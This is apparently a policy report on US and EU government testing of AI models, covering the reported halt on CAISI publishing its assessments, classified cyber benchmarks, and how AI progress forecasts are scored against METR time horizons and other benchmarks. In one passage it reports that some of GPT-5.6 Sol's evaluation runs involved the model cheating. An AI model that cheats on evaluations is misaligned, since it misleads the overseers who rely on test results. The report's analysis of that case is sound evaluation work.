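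### Access by agreement

CAISI had access agreements with five American developers by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, and on 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements let the government test models before and after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI plan.

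The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI depends on developers' continued goodwill. The announced purposes of the agreements are sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products and helping the government understand AI. They do not include publishing results. Even before the events of June, only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed appear to have led to public reports.

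### A classified process for cyber tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA handles electronic intelligence, and CISA protects civilian networks.

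As part of the process, the NSA's director also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role in designing the process but is not listed among those the director consults about the threshold.

A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early. The public release may therefore come much later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

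The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them. It doesn't name CAISI, and the new process covers only cyber capabilities. The order doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing a mathematics score, or even a cyber score from its own tests.

### The reported halt

Within a week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The same people said that CAISI was still testing models internally, and that the White House had told it to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. A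 White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but, in her quoted statement, didn't address the instruction to stop publishing.

The unnamed sources described both a concern about security and a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI.

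Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. His office released the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd cites the Journal's report as his source for the halt, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the instruction.

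Budd also reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But under the order the director makes "such a determination", which could refer to sharing the results or only to deciding which models are covered.

NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July despite the reported halt, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI followed. The GLM-5.2 report appeared about two weeks before the order's 60-day deadline, when the halt should still have applied. The instruction may have had exceptions or been lifted early, or the Journal's sources may have overstated it.

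Both July reports were about Chinese models, as were CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. An administration that wants to demonstrate American leadership has an obvious reason to allow such reports. They include scores for American models only for comparison, so a reader who relied on them would learn little about a new American model until CAISI compared a Chinese one with it.

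### The unpublished framework and the case for secrecy

The executive order also required a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. An unnamed White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

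Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites Politico, whose unnamed sources said the vetting would cover only top models from American developers. If so, American models would be vetted in secret while Chinese models remained the main subject of public reports.

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed cyber test can show attackers which techniques work, so AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Even a score can be sensitive. If the NSA found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of industrial controller, hostile governments would learn from the published result which model to steal and which systems to attack. Semafor adds that early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable,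 so a government would want to keep it private even without these risks.

Secrecy may also improve the tests, because a company is more likely to lend an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if a bad result won't reach its customers or competitors. This matters in a voluntary system, where a developer that dislikes the publication rules can stop taking part.

But these reasons don't justify hiding everything. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should classify details that would help attackers, but argues that it has no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. NIST already keeps the photos in its face recognition tests secret while publishing the method and error rates.

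The security argument also weakens with time. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves, though usually with its safeguards on. A broad score published some months after release would give attackers much less help than a detailed result published before it. The government could hold back results longer if they pointed to an unrepaired flaw.

### The centre in autumn 2026

The administration forced out CAISI director Collin Burns after four days in April because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director in November, and the head of NIST was its acting director, the Associated Press reported. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

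In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story citing the news site The Information. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already shared control of CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

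The Associated Press's November account of informal reporting to the White House is similar and relies on two unnamed former officials. It and the October account support each other, but outsiders can't tell how independent they are, because the sources may have heard the same things from the same colleagues.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim fits the lack of regular model assessments since August, but not the two reports from July. The centre still publishes guidance.

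### What still appears

On 24 November NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The guide uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, in place of AI. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. A common method would make uplift studies easier to compare, but a guide to running studies cannot replace their results.

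On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first benchmark from a research partnership that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions cover topics such as molecule design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can serve harmless or harmful purposes.

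Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the questions are a fair sample of dual-use chemistry. Models also answered most questions even when they recognised the possible harmful use.

DualChem's accuracy scores do not directly measure uplift, because a novice may be unable to use a correct answer in a laboratory or could already have found it in a textbook.

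Scale keeps the questions private, but its independence is open to question because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A public body could reduce that concern by rerunning the test itself and publishing the scores.

Some developers also offer their own measures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a basis for shared standards. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure.

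### What the European Commission may demand

The EU has taken the opposite approach to access. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through the AI Office, one of its departments.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the law. For models with "systemic risk", the documents include the developer's own test results and an explanation of how it tested. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline.

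Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the documents leave it unclear whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention a model's weights, so a developer might dispute a demand for a copy. Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

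CAISI has no comparable power to compel a developer, but its agreements can cover a model earlier. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. A developer can also avoid the Act's rules for a model by keeping that model out of the EU.

Article 92 is also better suited to inspections than to regular measurement. The Commission could try to justify testing every leading model once a year as an investigation of systemic risk, but nothing in the Act requires annual tests. If it tested only models that had caused concern, the results would be a poor measure of AI progress as a whole.

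Most of the AI Office's known work is preparation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including help with tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. In the joint exercise published that year, the AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles, which it needed no legal power to do. The Commission doesn't have to announce an evaluation under Article 92, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that it has never started one.

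The Commission doesn't have to publish the results of its evaluations. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and public security, though the Commission may publish findings that don't compromise these. The Act also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include scores. The public may therefore learn no more about a model's capabilities from the Commission's compulsory powers than from the NSA's classified tests.

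### The norms of official statistics

Governments have long had rules for publishing figures that their leaders might prefer to hide. In 2014, the UN General Assembly endorsed ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which aren't legally binding. Under these principles, a statistical office should release useful figures impartially, choose its methods on professional grounds and explain them. It should keep data about individual people and companies confidential and use that data only for statistics. The laws that govern its work should be public.

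National rules also require release dates to be set in advance. Britain's statistics code requires offices to announce a date at least four weeks ahead where practicable, and American agencies publish each year's dates for the main economic indicators before the year begins. People can then see on the day if a figure is missing. CAISI had no calendar for its assessments, so the public learned of the halt from anonymous officials who spoke to a newspaper.

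Such rules don't prevent political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak jobs figures. But the bureau released its next monthly jobs report on the scheduled date, and anyone could have noticed if it hadn't.

CAISI and the AI Office are not statistical offices, so these norms don't bind them. The table shows how far each arrangement meets the norms anyway.

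| Norm | CAISSI's public reports | Classified US tests | EU tests under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes results whether or not they are welcome | Not reliably | No | No duty to publish |
| Explains its methods | Largely | No | Procedure is in the Act, test methods need not be public |
| Makes its legal basis public | Partly, through announcements of the agreements | Partly, the order is public but the framework isn't | Yes |
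| Announces release dates | No | No | No |
| Keeps publication decisions separate from political leaders | No, if the unnamed sources are right | No | No |
| Uses companies' data only for statistics | No | No | No |

The norm of keeping companies' data confidential is a poor fit for AI testing. A statistical office combines individual companies' answers into a national total, but readers of an AI test usually want to know which model got which score. AISI's trends report came closer to statistical practice by leaving out the models' names.

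But the reason behind the norm still applies. A company that fears a fine will be careful about what it tells the tester. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, but it may still get less informal help than a body that can't punish anyone. An American developer has a similar reason for caution if its model's test results could lead the NSA to put the model in the covered group.

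An office can be separated from politics without being a completely independent agency. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is part of the Commission, like the AI Office, but EU law gives Eurostat's director-general sole responsibility for statistical methods and for the content and timing of releases. The EU could give the head of a testing unit the same protection, with an exception for details that would help attackers.

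NIST's AITE programme already follows some of these norms by publishing its scoring formulas and promising to post every result. But it has no fixed release dates, and it belongs to the same Commerce Department as CAISI.

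## How forecasts of AI progress have been scored so far

CAISI, AISI and the OECD don't publish capability results on a fixed schedule, and people who forecast AI progress have mostly used figures from companies, universities and private institutes. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, but several of the figures used to score them later turned out to be wrong or very imprecise.

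### Scoring rules and calibration

The simplest forecast is a probability that something will happen, such as a 70% chance that some model passes 55% on a test by June. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

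Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it rises to 0.30. Without the squaring, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for honesty and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule.

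The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 70% forecast gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Someone who gave a 1% chance to an event that happened gets −4.61, and someone who gave it 0.1% gets −6.91, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998).

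Both scoring rules are in use. Metaculus ranks AI models as forecasters by a measure based on logarithmic scores. ForecastBench, a test of how well language models predict world events, has used Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had the best Brier score of the models they tested, at 0.101. A forecaster who gave the right answer a probability of 68% every time would score about the same. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, still did better. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, ForecastBench switched in March 2026, without changing the rankings, to a Brier Index, on which coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

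Many AI forecasts are about a number, such as the best score on a benchmark, and spread probability over a range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole spread:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

Here x is the actual result and F(y) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than y. The bracket equals 1 when y is at or above x, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 40% and 60%, and the best model scores 55%. Her CRPS is 2.9 percentage points. A forecaster who named only 50% would get 5, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of the error. If the best model scored 80% instead, the first forecaster would get 26.7 and the second 30. The logarithmic score would be infinitely bad for both, since neither gave 80% any chance.

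A forecaster is calibrated if her 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time and her 90% intervals contain the result about 90% of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

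### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The table compares their central forecasts for 2022 with the results.

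| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Results on two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been calibrated and the benchmarks independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But the same advances in language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 5% figure suggests.

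The forecasters still greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. AI systems nearly reached that score three years early, with the 50.3% result published on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had been published a day later, it would have counted towards the following year, and the forecasters' error for 2022 would have been much smaller.

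Low pay might explain some of the error, as might Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some of the distributions could be. The prize pool of $5,000 over four years works out at about $20 per person per question. One experienced forecaster thought that a wider distribution might have captured the MMLU result. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits, and it had given only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

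Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI Forecasting* (2023) alongside those from Hypermind, Metaculus and a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He had already seen the 2022 results, so this shows only that a forecaster can correct an error after a surprise.

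The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, covering several kinds of risk as well as AI, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading benchmark).

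### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that began in summer 2025 and asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities. Most of the questions haven't reached their resolution dates, but two benchmark forecasts have already had problems.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied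 widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

However, the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post, so 33% means five correct answers. Each of the top four models at the time of the survey had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before. With 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 12% to 62%.

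The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set. GPT-5.2's result came from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A model with a 20% chance of solving any given hard problem would solve at least five out of 15 only 16% of the time, but over four such sets it would have a 51% chance of doing so at least once. The experts probably did underestimate progress, since a jump from one correct answer to five is unlikely to be pure luck, but we can't tell from this outcome by how much.

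In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon on software tasks that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

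That was already above the public's median forecast, with more than seven months to go. The question is about the longest horizon, so the outcome can only rise or stay the same unless METR revises its figures. The experts' and superforecasters' medians could still prove right if progress nearly stopped. Their longer-range forecasts look harder to defend. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028, but horizons would pass 8 hours in early 2027 if they doubled every seven months from May 2026.

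No benchmark settles whether artificial general intelligence exists, so LEAP instead asks its panel to forecast whether more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that it does. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. The question can then be settled, but the outcome is the panel's opinion, so a change in membership could change it. Such questions are also easy to misreport. After criticism from readers, the institute corrected the report and the post *Introducing LEAP*, which had misdescribed a question that asked panelists to predict a later judgement instead of giving their own.

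### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over all coding work at a fictional company and becomes superintelligent within 2027. Early the next year, the project's forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing the pace of real AI progress with the pace in the story. A score of 1 means that real progress matched the story's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

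Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They thought most of the predictions without numbers, such as that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users, were on schedule. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

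The 65% depends on how the project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging within each category first gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the categories because it didn't want computing power to dominate a measure of AI progress. That reason is sensible, but the grading rule would have been more convincing if the project had written it down in April 2025 instead of explaining it alongside the results.

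The individual outcomes pointed in different directions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
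- METR's 80% time horizon moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace.

The last result has two values because the graph that the project shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress was on schedule compared with the curve that the project's forecasting model should have produced, but a third too slow compared with the curve it published. The published curve is the fairer standard for judging a public forecast, while the corrected one is more useful for deciding whether the model works.

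The project also lowered its grade for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own research, because it had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. A METR trial had found that coding tools from that period slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, the project thought uplift had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) granted that this arguably made the grading too harsh, since uplift had grown during the year from a lower base.

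The project later put the overall pace at about 75% of what it had predicted. Valuation may be part of the reason, since the February grading had it at 44% of the predicted pace, but a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, put it about on trend. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, whereas its original model relied on METR's time horizons. Uplift is closer to what the project is trying to predict but harder to measure.

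None of these results is a probabilistic score like the Brier score or CRPS. The scenario describes one path and gives no probabilities, so the pace figure can show that the path was too fast, but not whether the forecasters were too confident. Simple counts of hits and misses have the same problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry survey, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether these were bold predictions, for which a 48% hit rate would be impressive, or safe ones, for which it would be poor.

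Forecasters did better in a survey of expectations for 2025 that asked about five benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecast was mostly close to the result, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, but they were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year against an actual 81%. Forecasters therefore don't always expect too little of AI, and speeding up every forecast to correct for underestimation would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

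### METR's time horizons as an outcome

LEAP, AI 2027 and many betting questions depend on METR's time horizons, and AISI borrowed METR's method for its cyber tasks. METR has revised both its set of tasks and the curve it fits to the results. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

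In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve fits its results only by falling to 50% at longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), while older models' horizons changed less. The 80% horizons generally went up, so the correction could worsen a forecaster's score on one question and improve it on another.

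Even the corrected curve can give a model a lower 50% horizon when its results improve. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

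*Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a question on the prediction market site Manifold, shows how such changes can affect a bet. Traders bet on the highest 50% horizon that METR reports for any model released by 31 August 2026, with two extra months for results to appear. They choose between under 6 hours, 6–8, 8–12, 12–16, 16–24, and 24 or more.

If Opus 4.6 had remained the best model, "8–12 hours" would have won by one minute, because the model's corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. Before the correction, its horizon was almost certainly above 12 hours, and "12–16" would have won. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, so "6–8" would have won. Most of this drop comes from excluding a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.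 There are so few long tasks that a handful can move the result by several hours.

METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. For a 12-hour horizon, that means 6 to 24 hours, which covers four of Manifold's six answers. One of the method's main developers warned in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

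The best models are now too capable for the suite to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite therefore can't reliably separate Manifold's top two answers. METR also says its list doesn't include all of the most capable models. As of mid-August, the list had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so "the best horizon per METR" can leave out the best model.

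In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, as a median estimate. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 by the end of the year. Within weeks, the researcher thought 24 hours was too low. In a small poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of 68% that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a number good enough to settle the question.

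METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. At 11 hours, the model would be slightly behind Opus 4.6. Either of the other two values would make it by far the best model METR had measured, but both are well beyond the range in which METR considers its task suite reliable. A forecaster could have predicted the model's abilities perfectly without knowing which of the three estimates would be used to score the forecast.

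### Corrected and abandoned benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks have had flaws too. Epoch AI has now corrected the errors in FrontierMath, which affected 42% of its problems. If an answer key is wrong on 10 out of 100 problems, a perfect model scores 90%, and a forecast of 95% fails however good AI becomes. Correcting the key then raises scores even though no model has improved.

OpenAI has abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which AI 2027 and the survey for 2025 both predicted too much progress. If faulty test cases held scores down, some of the apparent slowness in 2025 came from the benchmark rather than the models. A forecasting question that relied on OpenAI to publish its own score could no longer be settled. CAISI still reported scores on the benchmark in July 2026, so a question that named CAISI's figure could be settled for the models CAISI chose to test.

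Public bodies supplied almost none of the outcomes used to score forecasts so far. LEAP comes closest with a question on the capacity of very large data centres, which uses a definition from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation. The agency estimated 36 gigawatts for 2024, and the median expert expects 92 by the end of 2030. Data centre capacity is an input to AI rather than a measure of its capabilities. The closest case for capabilities is the OECD experts' projections of AI performance on the OECD's adult skills test, which have not yet been scored.

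## How official measurements could score AI forecasts

Economists' experience is the closest practical guide to scoring AI forecasts against official measurements. They have scored forecasts against official figures for more than fifty years and have had to decide what to do when a government revises a figure after the forecasts fall due. AI testers also revise their figures when they correct answer keys, refit scales or replace tasks.

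### Economic forecasts and revised figures

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which began in 1968, is the longest-running quarterly record of American economic forecasts. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes how it works. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, send out a questionnaire as soon as the government publishes GDP for the previous quarter. The forecasters have just over a week to reply, and the results come out about two weeks after the GDP figure. Each forecaster gives single numbers for the current quarter and the next four, and assigns probabilities to ranges of growth, inflation and unemployment.

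The bank publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names. Research on other surveys suggests that some forecasters exaggerate to attract publicity when their names appear beside their forecasts. Stark looked for this behaviour in the SPF and found no evidence of it.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. It revises its estimates for recent years each July. It also changes definitions and methods about every five years, which can alter figures as far back as 1947. Each published version is called a vintage.

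The revisions can be very large. In late 1974, American output first appeared to be falling at an annual rate of 9.1%, as steep a fall as in the Great Depression. *Revisionist History* (Runkle, 1998) gives the later estimate as 1.6%. Between 1961 and 1996, the typical revision to a quarter's growth was 71% as large as the typical error of a simple forecast made one quarter ahead.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* stores old vintages of economic data. Researchers can use it to see which figures a forecaster had at the time and to score the same forecast against an early figure or a later revision.

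*Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) did this for SPF forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP, made between 1971 and 2023. The average error in the table is the official figure minus the forecast, in percentage points. The p-value is the chance of an average error at least that far from zero if the forecasters had no bias.

| Vintage used as the outcome | Average error | p-value |
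|---|---|---|
| About three months after the quarter | 0.05 | 0.157 |
| First annual revision | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Last before a change of method | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Latest, January 2025 | 1.21 | below 0.001 |

Every row scores the same forecasts against a different vintage of the figures. There is no good evidence of bias against the earliest figures, but the forecasts were too low on average against every later vintage. The average shortfall against the latest vintage was 1.2 percentage points, for a share that ranged from about 4% to 12%.

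Croushore makes a case for using the last vintage of the data before a change of method. A forecaster in 1971 could not have known that in 2013 the government would start counting intellectual property products as output, which raised GDP for most past periods. But Croushore does not think any vintage is right for every purpose.

An earlier reversal is less clear-cut. *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (Croushore, 2006) tested SPF inflation forecasts from 1971 to 1981. The forecasts failed a bias test against the latest data (p = 0.012) but passed against data from before the next change of method (p = 0.110). The estimated relationship between forecasts and outcomes hardly changed, and the forecasts passed mostly because the margin of error was larger, so the pass is weak evidence that the forecasters were unbiased. Over the full period from 1971 to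 2004, the forecasts passed against both versions of the data.

Data revisions may affect comparisons between forecasters less than they affect absolute scores. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored the survey's forecasts for 1985 to 2007 against five vintages of the data. The typical error in forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth was 1.40 percentage points against the first release and 1.87 against figures published nine quarters later. But when the survey was more accurate than a simple statistical model on one vintage, it was usually more accurate on the others too, though sometimes by less.

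Forecasters can also draw the wrong lesson from past errors if they measure them against a poorly matched vintage of the data. In his 2025 paper, Croushore simulated a researcher who, at each date, used the latest available data to measure the recent bias in the profit forecasts, then adjusted the next forecast to remove it. He scored the original and adjusted forecasts against the early figures. When the researcher used five years of past errors, the typical error of the adjusted forecasts was 39% larger than that of the originals.

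### Choosing the series and the models

Suppose a public testing office reports AI models' abilities on a single scale like CAISI's, and forecasters want to predict the highest score in its report for 2027. The forecasting question has to name the scale, test version, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.

It also has to specify which models count. If the office decides which models to test, a forecaster has to predict its choices as well as AI progress. A better rule would cover every general-purpose model that five named developers have on public sale on 1 October 2027, in the version available that day and at its highest reasoning setting. This would exclude models that a developer has shared only with selected partners. It would also miss models from a sixth company that overtook those five, but everyone would know about that limit in advance.

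The number of models matters because the highest of several imprecise scores tends to be too high. CAISI's margin of 28 points corresponds to a standard error of about 14. If all the models had exactly the same ability and independent errors of that size, the highest score would be too high by an average of about 16 points with five models and about 22 with ten. An office that could add or drop models could therefore change the outcome even if AI capabilities stayed the same.

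### Choosing the vintage

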